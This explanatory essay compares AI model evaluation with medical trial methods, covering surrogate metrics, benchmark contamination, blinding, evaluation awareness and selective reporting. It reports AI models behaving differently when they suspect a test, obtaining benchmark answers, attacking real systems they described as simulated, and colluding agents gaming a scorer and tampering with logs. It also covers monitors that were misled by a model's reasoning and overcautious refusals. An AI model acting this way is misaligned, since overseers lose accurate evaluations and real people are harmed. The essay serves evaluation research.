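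Noise can produce the opposite mistake. In Schultzberg's main example, the true squared correlation between score gains and outcome gains is 0.6. But the company sees only estimates of both. True score gains have a variance of 4 from one change to another, and testing on a limited number of questions adds a variance of 1. Only 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, of the variance in the measured score gains is therefore real. True outcome gains are much smaller, with a variance of 0.09, and the limited number of customers in each A/B test adds another 0.09, so only half of that variance is real. The squared correlation that the company observes will be about

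0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

A team that found 0.24 might abandon a useful test. But the team knows roughly how noisy its measurements are, so it can subtract the noise and estimate the true value. The estimate is still rough, even with data from 200 past changes.

A correlation of this strength lets the company decide on only a few changes without an A/B test. Suppose it accepts a risk of at most 10% that a change it releases will fail to help customers. It can then release any change that raises the score by at least 2.94 points and, with the same risk of error, drop any that lowers it by at least 3.02 points. In Schultzberg's example, 14% of changes meet the first threshold and 6% meet the second, so the other 80% still need an A/B test.

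Schultzberg also tried the method on real experiments by the website Upworthy, which had shown readers different headlines for the same article and counted their clicks. In 183 of these experiments, a language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. After correction for noise, gains in clarity explained only about 2% of the variation in gains in clicks. To keep the risk of a bad release to 10%, a headline's clarity rating would have had to rise 134 points on a 100-point scale, so under the method all 183 changes needed a live test.

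This is weak evidence against AI tests in general, because the model marked headlines down for withholding the point to force a click, and withholding the point may well attract clicks. But the example does show how the method keeps people from relying on a test that measures the wrong thing. Checking the model's ratings against human ratings of clarity would not have revealed the problem.

Using a language model as the grader adds a further risk, because it may miss more of one version's good replies than the other's. Suppose a new version of the chatbot truly gives 2 percentage points more good replies, but the grader marks 87% of its good replies as good and 90% of the old version's, perhaps because it scores the new version's style lower. With these figures, from Schultzberg's example, the measured effect is a loss of 0.25 points. Grading more replies with the same model would only make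 the company more confident in the wrong answer. People would have to grade samples from both versions to find the error.

A test that worked when the company adopted it may also stop working. Once the company releases high-scoring changes without A/B tests, it no longer finds out whether those changes help. Schultzberg recommends still A/B testing a random share of them. The proposal to check biology benchmarks with regular laboratory trials is based on the same reasoning.

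### Do benchmarks measure what they claim to?

Most benchmarks have no record of how past changes to a model turned out in use, so nobody can calculate their trial-level surrogacy. Researchers can still examine their construct validity, which is how well a test measures what its makers say it measures. A set of mathematical word problems may be called a reasoning test, but a model can fail it by misreading a sentence, making an arithmetic mistake or giving the answer in the wrong format. It can also pass by recognising a familiar type of problem.

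For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks published at leading conferences up to 2024. The experts judged how the makers had designed and described their benchmarks. Many benchmarks were meant to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, that their makers had not clearly defined. Only 16% used statistical methods to compare models, so readers of the others often could not tell whether one model was better or had scored higher by chance. A poorly described benchmark may still predict something useful, but its makers have given buyers little reason to think it does.

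Contamination threatens a score more directly. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a certain kind of problem, but has seen a fifth of the benchmark's questions and memorized the answers. It will score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%, and will appear better than a model that scores 65% without having seen any of the questions. Contamination raises the score without improving the ability, much as encainide improved patients' heart traces without helping their hearts.

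Researchers can measure contamination by testing models on newly written questions. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new problems to match a popular benchmark of school mathematics. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. The leading models showed little sign of a drop, so contamination could explain some high scores but not most of the progress in mathematics. Evaluators now often keep their questions secret or replace them regularly, which makes the scores more trustworthy but harder for outsiders to check.

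Even a valid, uncontaminated test of a model's knowledge may poorly predict what happens when people use the model. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) reanalysed a randomised trial in which members of the public used language models to diagnose conditions in medical scenarios. Given complete descriptions written by doctors, the models alone identified the right condition 95% of the time. People using the models did so only 34% of the time, no better than people without them.

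Raman and colleagues changed the test step by step to find what caused the 61-point drop in accuracy. When the models received descriptions written by ordinary users, accuracy fell to 83%, presumably because people left out or misreported details. When the information came out over a conversation instead of in one message, it fell further, to 64%. The remaining drop, from 64% to 34%, occurred between the models' answers and the users' decisions.

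A better benchmark could reproduce the first 31 points of this loss by using realistic questions and conversations. The other 30 depend on whether people understand and follow the advice, so measuring them requires an experiment with people. The exact split comes from a single trial of models from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions and explain themselves more clearly, but a benchmark without users can't show whether people now understand and follow the models' advice.

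Favourable opinions are an unreliable substitute for measured outcomes too. Raman and colleagues describe a study in which health workers used a language model to help decide which patients to test for conditions such as malaria. The model led them to reconsider their decisions, and they preferred the notes it had helped to write, but they did not get better at testing the patients who needed it.

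### Who decides the right answer?

Most medical benchmarks take the right answer from experts or official documents. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should instead use what happened to real patients. They started from a review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models. Of these, 789 nominally concerned the choice of treatment, and 180 of those actually focused on treatment and could be reused as benchmarks. Only 16 of the 180 judged answers by real treatment outcomes.

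16 in 4,609 overstates the neglect somewhat, because most of the evaluations concerned other tasks, such as diagnosis or paperwork. A fairer comparison is 16 of the 180 reusable treatment benchmarks, or 9%, which is still very low for a field whose purpose is to make patients better. Of the 789 evaluations that concerned treatment, 702 relied on guidelines or human opinion.

If cardiologists had graded a benchmark in the mid-1980s, they might well have given full marks to a model that recommended arrhythmia drugs to suppress extra beats in heart attack survivors. They would have marked down a model that correctly advised against the drugs.

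Kaul and Khurshid find a similar weakness in HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark on which a language model, GPT-4.1, grades other models' answers to health questions. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 agreed with clinicians about as often as they agreed with each other. GPT-4.1 and two clinicians judged whether an answer was free of factual errors in 5,105 cases, and all three agreed in 66% of them. If GPT-4.1 was wrong every time they did not all agree, its accuracy was 66% and the clinicians' about 88%. If it was right in all those cases, its accuracy was 100% and theirs about 79%. Both extremes are implausible, but the agreement data can't rule out either, because nobody checked the answers against anything except opinion.

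Another problem is that guidelines describe typical patients. Kaul and Khurshid discuss an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen feet. Her doctor recognised that one of her heart drugs was causing the swelling, replaced that drug and reduced the diuretic she was taking for the swelling. OpenEvidence, an AI service that bases its answers on published medical evidence, recommended a higher dose of the diuretic. Kaul and Khurshid chose this single case to support their argument, but a benchmark that rewarded agreement with the guidelines could have marked OpenEvidence's answer as correct.

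One proposal is to test models on the results of past randomised trials, for example by asking which of two treatments worked better. This would avoid the cost of running new trials, but the published results may already be in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. Patient records offer new cases, but the sickest patients often receive different treatments from the others, a problem that randomisation was meant to solve.

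### Tests closer to the outcome

Some AI evaluations now measure something close to what buyers want. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that human professionals have already completed for pay, such as animations, architectural drawings and small video games. Reviewers judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

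This rise is far too large to be due to chance. With the index's original 240 projects, the 95% interval around 41.3% runs from about 35% to 48%. The rise is also much harder to dismiss than one on a multiple-choice test, because a finished drawing that matches a professional's is worth money in itself.

The index still does not measure what happens when a business uses an agent. Suppose a client would pay a freelancer $600 for a project. Trying an agent first costs $20, and checking its work costs another $100. If the work is not good enough, the client hires the freelancer after all. At a success rate of 2.5%, the average cost is $120 + 0.975 × $600 = $705, which is more than hiring the freelancer directly. At 21% it is $594, about the same, and at 41.3% it is $472. If checking cost $300, even the best agent would lose the client money. Whether an agent saves money depends largely on its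 success rate, but also on how hard its failures are to spot.

### When a surrogate is worth the risk

Waiting for the final outcome also has drawbacks, and with a rare disease there may be too few patients for a survival trial. The FDA's early approvals, which AIDS activists had pressed for, often rest on surrogate evidence. AJMC reports that 50 of the 206 accelerated approvals between 2013 and 2024 were for uses outside cancer, and that the trials behind those 50 used 22 different surrogate or intermediate endpoints. A surrogate can also make sense in an early trial, where researchers only want to know whether a drug has enough effect to justify a larger study.

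AI may give medicine new surrogates. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict a patient's future illness from a cheap measurement, such as a heart trace. A trial could compare the predictions before and after treatment instead of waiting years for heart failure to develop. But a model that predicts heart failure very accurately in untreated patients may miss a treatment's effect if the effect doesn't appear on the trace. Dean and colleagues say researchers can't test for this problem without outcomes from treated patients, and suggest collecting a small number of these to correct the estimate. The risk is much smaller when AI only automates an established measurement. The FDA has accepted one such tool, which assesses liver tissue samples, for use in trials.

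The case for surrogates is in some ways stronger for AI products than in medicine. A study that follows users for two years would describe a model that few people still use. Many product changes are also easy to reverse, so a company that relies on a misleading score can often undo the damage within days. The damage is harder to undo when people can download the model or when its decisions affect someone's health.

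The harm from a misleading score also depends on the direction of its error. The arrhythmia drugs looked better than they were, and patients died as a result. A benchmark of dangerous knowledge can instead overstate the risk. Models had outscored most expert virologists on written questions, yet access to leading models gave novices no clear advantage in Active Site's laboratory trial. A developer that added safeguards because of the high scores may have refused some legitimate requests unnecessarily, but it could justify that caution without proof that the scores predict harm. It would need such proof to cite low scores as a reason to remove safeguards.

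## What if the subject knows it is being tested?

Low scores on a test of dangerous behaviour are reassuring only if the model would behave the same way outside the test. Medicine uses blinding to deal with a similar problem, the effect of patients' and doctors' expectations on a trial's results.

### A sham operation for angina

In the late 1950s, American surgeons took up a simple operation for angina, chest pain that occurs when the heart muscle is short of blood. The surgeon made small cuts in the chest and tied off two arteries that run beside the breastbone. In theory, the blocked blood would then reach the heart through smaller vessels. Most patients said they had less pain afterwards.

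In Seattle, Leonard Cobb and colleagues tested the operation on 17 patients and published the results in 1959. The surgeon exposed the arteries in every patient, then opened an envelope with an instruction to tie them or leave them alone. Neither the patients nor the doctors who later assessed them knew whose arteries had been tied. Over the next six months, five of the eight patients with tied arteries reported improving by more than 40%, and so did five of the nine who'd had the sham operation. In 1960 Grey Dimond and colleagues in Kansas published a similar trial of 18 patients, in which all five sham patients and most of the other 13 improved markedly. Surgeons soon gave up the operation.

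These trials were tiny. In Cobb's, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 40 percentage points in favour of the sham to 54 in favour of the real operation, so the operation could still have had a real benefit. But surgeons had offered it because their patients improved, and in the trials patients improved about as often after the sham. Since every patient had some kind of operation, the trials couldn't show how much of the improvement came from expectation and how much from the ordinary ups and downs of angina. The trials also had an ethical flaw. Cobb's patients knew they were helping to evaluate the operation, but nobody told them that some would get only the cuts.

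*Empirical Evidence of Bias* (1995), by Kenneth Schulz and colleagues, estimated the effect of missing precautions using 250 trials from 33 meta-analyses, mostly on pregnancy and childbirth. It compared well-protected trials with poorly protected trials of the same kinds of treatment. Trials without adequate allocation concealment, in which staff might foresee a patient's group, exaggerated the odds ratio by 41%. Trials without double-blinding exaggerated it by 17%.

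Suppose 20% of untreated patients die and a drug does nothing. A trial with a bias of 41% would typically report that about 13% of treated patients died, and one with a bias of 17% would report about 17%. The figure for blinding is less certain. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard et al., 2020) examined 1,153 trials and found no average difference in estimated effects between blinded and unblinded ones, though its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a bias of the size Schulz found. Blinding should matter most for outcomes that depend on someone's judgement, such as pain, and least for deaths.

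### Blinding the people in an AI trial

Participants in an uplift study know whether they have a chatbot, and no placebo would fool them for long. Researchers therefore blind the assessors, as Active Site did in its laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues also used fixed criteria for success, such as the share of cells still alive, which left the assessors little room for opinion. They gave everyone four hours of training in using AI before assigning the groups. The people without AI could still have become discouraged and tried less hard, but the two groups reported similar effort and frustration throughout, so this probably didn't distort the result much.

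Blinding is easier when the subject is a model's written answer. Testers can remove the model's name and shuffle the answers before a person or another model grades them, but they can't easily remove the model's style. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), six language models judged whether real coding sessions looked like tests. All six rated sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like, mainly because of how the model wrote. The judges showed little bias towards models from their own company. They were judging realism rather than quality, but a grader that reacts to style in one task may well do so in the other.

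### Can a model tell that it is in a test?

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, became a concern only once models got good at it. It matters if it changes how a model behaves. Suppose a model deceives its user in 10% of cases when it suspects nothing and in 1% when it suspects a test. Suppose also that it suspects a test in 80% of tests and in 20% of real conversations. Testers will see deception in 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8% of tests. Users will encounter it in 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2% of conversations, about three times as often.

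The simplest way to measure this ability is to ask the model. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. Its overall score was still below the 0.92 that people scored, as *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes.

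Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models and transcripts. The 12 models they tested scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than its predecessors. Those models date from early 2026 or before, so today's best models may well score higher.

Asking a model whether it is being tested raises the possibility of a test, so a model that answers correctly might never have thought of it during a task. The wording of the questions also matters. Needham and colleagues had chosen their questions for one model, and Li and colleagues found that using a fixed set for every model could lower a score by up to 0.08. The choice of real conversations can also change the ranking of models, because some of those conversations were written by models whose style looks more natural.

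Testers can instead read the reasoning that a model writes while it works and count how often it mentions being tested, which avoids suggesting the idea to it. Li and colleagues report that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% as Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic then withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had so clearly recognised the scenarios (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on another leading model for the same reason. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports significantly more of these remarks than in earlier models but only modest effects on behaviour.

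Counting how often models say they are being tested gives only a minimum for how often they recognise a test. Li and colleagues cite a finding that models without written reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, although nothing in their behaviour suggests that they are unaware. OpenAI warns that models' reasoning about oversight may stop appearing in readable form as training continues. If developers trained models not to mention tests, the count would fall even if the models still recognised them.

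Researchers therefore also look inside the model. A common tool is a linear probe, a simple statistical classifier that they train on the numbers a model computes as it reads. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models, with an AUROC above 0.7. But the probes may have picked up a difference in format or topic that has no influence on what the model does, so this result doesn't show that the models knew they were being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) ran eight experiments on 37 open models, partly to tell real awareness from reactions to format, and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

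Anthropic's system cards now report internal measures of this kind. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, these measures indicated that the model was aware of being tested in about 29% of audit scenarios. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the card, suggests that behaviour in the other 71% is a more reliable guide. It may be, but those scenarios are not a random sample. If the model recognised the most extreme scenarios as tests, the rest would be milder and give it less reason to misbehave anyway.

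In the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, awareness of a test appeared to shape a choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains that an investigator with tools for reading internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. The percentage counts transcripts that score 6 or more. cheema objects that the card doesn't estimate whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to discount the rest of the safety results.

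### Changing what the model suspects

Researchers can answer cheema's question by running the same scenario twice, once normally and once after weakening the internal activity that goes with suspicion of a test. When Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, the model cooperated more often with people who wanted to misuse it, but deception and power-seeking changed little. Even with its suspicion suppressed, the model misbehaved less than two unmodified earlier models. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites another study in which removing reasoning about tests led models to take more covert actions.

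These results are better evidence than a count of suspicious remarks, because the scenario stays the same. But the activity that researchers suppress may also represent something else, such as general caution, and a less cautious model would assist with misuse more often whether or not it suspected a test. A useful control is a random change of the same size inside the model, which serves as a kind of placebo.

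Raising suspicion is easier, since testers can tell the model it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a programming task that tempts them to cheat, and in some runs added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line may have acted partly as a hint to behave well, though it made almost no difference to Fable 5.1.

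Awareness of being tested can also inflate a model's ability score. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web-search benchmark it was facing and obtained the answers. In those cases, its score no longer measured how well it could search.

### When a model treats the real world as a test

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which the company's models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. Anthropic first concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It later withdrew this explanation, admitting that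 it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

The main reason for doubt came from Claude Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, the copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic then replayed an important moment with stronger signs that the systems were real. The share of replies that mentioned that the systems might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the target was real reliably stopped it from taking its original route.

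This makes an honest mistake less likely, though it doesn't show that the model knew the truth and hid it. Anthropic calls the behaviour biased reasoning and recklessness. Of the other models, one stopped once it concluded that its surroundings were real, although it usually carried on when Anthropic replayed the same point. Another had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack.

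Training may be part of why models suspect they are being tested. They do much of their training in simulated environments, so when they are unsure whether a situation is real, "this is a simulation" has usually been the right answer. Patients in a drug trial haven't been through thousands of earlier trials.

The incident also showed why an assessor should not always see the subject's explanation. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a model that looks for dangerous behaviour, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the reasoning, in which the model kept describing the systems as simulated, and about 50% when it could not. Hiding the reasoning worked much better in this case, but reasoning can also reveal bad intentions, which is why many people who work on AI safety want monitors to read it. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning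 would be safer.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing that the environment was fake, which this time was true. The test therefore can't show what they would do in a real system. Anthropic's testing before release hadn't revealed how serious the problem was, and its September card raised the assessed catastrophic risk of misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

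Models can cause harm during a test even when testers intend them to have internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access when it tested Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

In another case, the agents knew they were being tested and tried to influence the result. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately began exchanging messages during a security evaluation, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and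 collaboration* that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. Some also tried to tamper with the logs.

The apparent motive was to learn how the scoring worked. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that 7% of the transcripts investigators examined were fake. Blinding can't solve this problem. A patient who guesses she is taking the placebo may report more pain, but she usually can't rewrite the hospital's records. Evaluators of capable agents have to keep the scoring program and the records out of the agents' reach, then check both for interference.

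### Is there a workable equivalent of blinding?

Testers can try to make tests look real. This should help against models that recognize tests by crude signs, such as an implausible name or an email that reads as if a model wrote it. Anthropic says its own simulated scenarios sometimes contain such signs. Making tests look real gets harder as models improve, and it may also backfire, because the more convincing simulations a model sees in training, the more reason it has to suspect that a real system is another simulation.

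Testers can also take a real past conversation, remove the last reply and have the new model write its own. The user's messages are then authentic, but the earlier replies still come from another model. Li and colleagues found that even after they replaced up to nine of the most recent messages, the original model still influenced how test-like the conversation looked. They recommend using conversations with models from the same family as the one being tested, which developers have but outside evaluators often don't.

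Replayed conversations work well for measuring common failures, such as flattery or wrong advice, but poorly for finding rare ones. If a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations, a replay of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of including a case. Replays also work less well for agents. Once an agent takes an action that differs from the original, the tester has to invent what happens next, and the test becomes a simulation again.

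Measurements of a model's internal states can reveal a suspicion of being tested that the model doesn't mention, and experiments that suppress this suspicion can estimate its effect. But developers have no independent record of what a model suspected to check these results against. Anthropic warns that one of its tools, which describes internal states in ordinary language, can produce false descriptions. When a tool detects no suspicion, it may simply have missed it. In the limitations of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

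A more modest goal is to make awareness matter less. When surgeons can't blind their patients, they can measure an outcome that expectations hardly affect. AI testers can likewise compare a model's behaviour when they tell it that it is being tested, when they say nothing and when they suppress its suspicion. If it behaves the same in all three cases, whether it recognises tests matters less. cheema calls this evaluation invariance, and Anthropic asks for it in its published principles for Claude.

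If a model knows its ability is being tested, it may hold back and fail, but a pass still shows that it has the ability unless it cheated. Failure is also the result a developer wants to report as evidence of safety, so it needs a stronger check than a pass does.

None of these methods can show what a model will do when it is sure that the situation is real and the stakes are high. Testers can't create that situation without risking the harm they are trying to prevent. The incidents of 2026 provided some evidence of this kind, but only because the tests had gone wrong, and even then investigators couldn't establish what the models had believed.

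## Are unfavourable results published, and can readers check the rest?

Even a randomised, blinded test that measures the right outcome can mislead people if they hear about it only when the result is good. Outsiders usually can't measure this publication bias, because they don't know which results are missing. Antidepressants are an exception, because a company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must give the FDA the results of all its later-stage trials, and researchers can compare the FDA's reviews with what the journals published.

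### The missing antidepressant trials

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's judgements of 74 studies of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, with what journals published. The FDA had judged 38 of the studies positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Of the other 36, which had negative or questionable results, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive, and only three appeared as not positive. As a result, 48 of the 51 published studies (94%) looked positive, whereas the FDA had judged only 38 of all 74 (51%) to be so.

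The journals overstated the drugs' effect by 32% on average, and by up to 69% for individual drugs. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether researchers and companies had failed to submit the bad results or journals had turned them down.

A failed trial can look positive if its authors change the outcome they emphasise. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes. Each has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant result in the drug's favour by luck. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. Researchers who can choose their main outcome after seeing the data will therefore find a false success about nine times as often as those who must name it first.

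*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* followed the same 74 trials and 31 newer ones. Of the 52 trials that the FDA considered negative or questionable, 27 were never published. Ten were published as positive because the authors left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome with a secondary one. Another five had abstracts that called the treatment effective. Someone who read only the abstracts would therefore have seen at most ten of the 52 trials reported as failures.

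Some of the missing results were hidden in articles that combined several trials. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* found that 32 of the original 74 trials had no article of their own, but 23 of those 32 contributed data to combined articles. One trial of the drug duloxetine appears in 44 combined articles. For most trials that appeared only in combined articles, readers still could not find out how the drug had compared with placebo. *Reporting bias in medical research* lists examples from 40 medical conditions, so the problem is not confined to antidepressants.

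### Checklists, registers and the law

The first remedy was CONSORT, a 1996 checklist for reports of randomised trials. The latest revision, the *CONSORT 2025 statement* by Hopewell and colleagues, asks authors to state the outcomes they planned to measure and to declare and explain any changes. Changes are allowed because researchers sometimes find a better measure after they start. However, the checklist doesn't help with trials that are never reported.

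Pre-registration can help with that. Researchers enter a trial and its main outcome in a public register before the first patient joins, so outsiders can later see whether the results went unpublished or the outcome changed. A 1997 US law created such a register, ClinicalTrials.gov, for trials of treatments for serious diseases. According to *Registration of clinical trials* (Bhatt, 2008), drug companies and researchers at first resisted wider registration because they feared it would be a burden and stifle competition.

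Medical journals overcame much of this resistance. In September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would refuse to publish unregistered trials (*The ICMJE and URM*). From 1 July 2005, new trials had to register before enrolling anyone, and trials already under way had until 13 September. The editors had no legal authority, but researchers badly wanted to publish in their journals. The editors also warned that they would treat an entry with missing or uninformative fields as inadequate (*Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias*). A 2007 US law also required the organisers of many trials to report the results.

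### Did the remedies work?

Registration soon became normal, though not universal. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* describes a massive increase in registration after 2005, but cites a 2009 study in which 28% of the trials published in ten leading journals were unregistered. In Japan, registrations peaked around the September 2005 deadline and then stayed below 40 a month for about two and a half years (*Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*). Some drop was inevitable once the backlog of older trials had been registered. But registrations rose steeply again from April 2009, so many trials had probably gone unregistered in between.

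It is harder to tell whether registration made the reporting of results more honest. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart trials of drugs and supplements funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

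Registration could explain the drop because it prevents researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the results. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main one. If researchers could have made that measure the main outcome afterwards, these trials might have looked successful.

But these figures can't show that registration was the cause. Every later trial had registered and no earlier one had, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have produced the same pattern. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge this, noting that ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and that the institute had become more involved in running the trials. They could rule out one other explanation, that later trials compared new drugs with better treatments, because about the same share of trials used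 a placebo in both periods.

Their list of trials shows that a change in endpoints explains little of the drop in successes. About half of the earlier trials used a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, as the main outcome, compared with four of the later ones. A drug can improve a surrogate more easily than it can prevent deaths. But among trials that counted events such as deaths, strokes and heart attacks, successes still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

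The dates cast more doubt on the idea that registration was responsible. Twelve of the 25 registered trials had received their first funding by 1996, before the law that created the register. Few if any of those twelve could have registered before enrolling patients, and their organisers had probably chosen the main outcome years earlier. Registration may have stopped them from changing it later, but the institute's closer supervision could equally have done so.

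Antidepressants provide a fairer before-and-after comparison, because the FDA's files show what journals should have reported. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated an earlier check of journal articles against these files, this time for 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones (47%). For the older drugs, the paper puts the share of negative trials reported accurately at 11%. The exaggeration of the average effect halved, from 0.10 to 0.05 on a standardised scale.

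Negative trials with register numbers were published much more often. Eight of the 15 had a number, and all eight appeared in journals, six of them accurately. Only one of the seven without a number appeared. This fits the idea that companies find it harder to withhold a trial's results when outsiders know the trial exists. But five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, so a single company's habits might account for most of the difference. The newer trials were also about three times as large as the older ones, and large trials are harder to hide.

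### Who checks the outcomes?

Even when a trial is registered and published, someone has to compare the article with the plan. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this in *COMPare* for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They used the protocol written before the trial began or, if they could not find one, the register entry. They counted a change from the plan as correct reporting if the article declared it. Only nine of the 67 trials passed.

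That figure makes the reporting look worse than it was, because one missing secondary outcome was enough to fail a trial, and the average trial had planned 12. More seriously, 13 trials left out a main outcome. Each article also added, on average, about five undeclared outcomes that were not in the plan. Goldacre and colleagues did not assess whether any of this changed a trial's conclusions.

The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the other 58 trials. The journals published 23.

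| Journal | Trials checked | Trials with a public protocol | Main outcomes correctly reported | Correction letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 19 | 27 of 28 | 0 of 20 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 7 | 18 of 22 | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 3 | 24 of 34 | 16 of 20 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 0 | 4 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 0 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

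CONSORT listed all five journals as endorsers. When challenged, the *New England Journal* replied that it had never required authors to comply, and that readers could compare an article with the plan themselves. That comparison took the team one to seven hours per trial. Editors at *Annals* wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". They were defending the right to improve a plan, which CONSORT already allows as long as authors declare the change.

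The history mostly supports the idea that rules work when someone enforces them. Registration rose sharply when editors made it a condition of publication. The same journals endorsed the rule on outcomes but did not enforce it, and it was widely broken. Editors could enforce the registration rule with little effort, because a missing register number takes seconds to spot.

But in the table, the two journals that rejected every letter had the best record on main outcomes, and the two that published every letter had the worst. Journals where more trials had a public protocol reported main outcomes more accurately, perhaps because authors are more careful when anyone can look up their plan. However, the numbers for *Annals* and the *BMJ* are tiny, and the pattern does not hold for secondary outcomes. The team also had to judge trials without a protocol by their register entries, which may be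 vaguer and harder to match.

### The best of 27 variants

AI developers have the same reasons as drug companies to publish their best results, but no regulator holds a complete set of AI test results to check the published ones against. The clearest evidence of selective reporting comes from a public leaderboard whose records outsiders could partly reconstruct.

On Chatbot Arena, a user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses millions of these votes to give each model a score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in 2025. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, a competitor that submits its own models to the site.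 Their main point follows from simple statistics, since the best of many scores tends to overstate how good a model is.

Suppose a company submits *N* equally good versions of a model. Each score contains some luck, because each version meets different users and opponents. If the luck has a standard deviation of *σ* points, the best of the *N* scores will exceed the true score by an average of

*c*(*N*) × *σ*,

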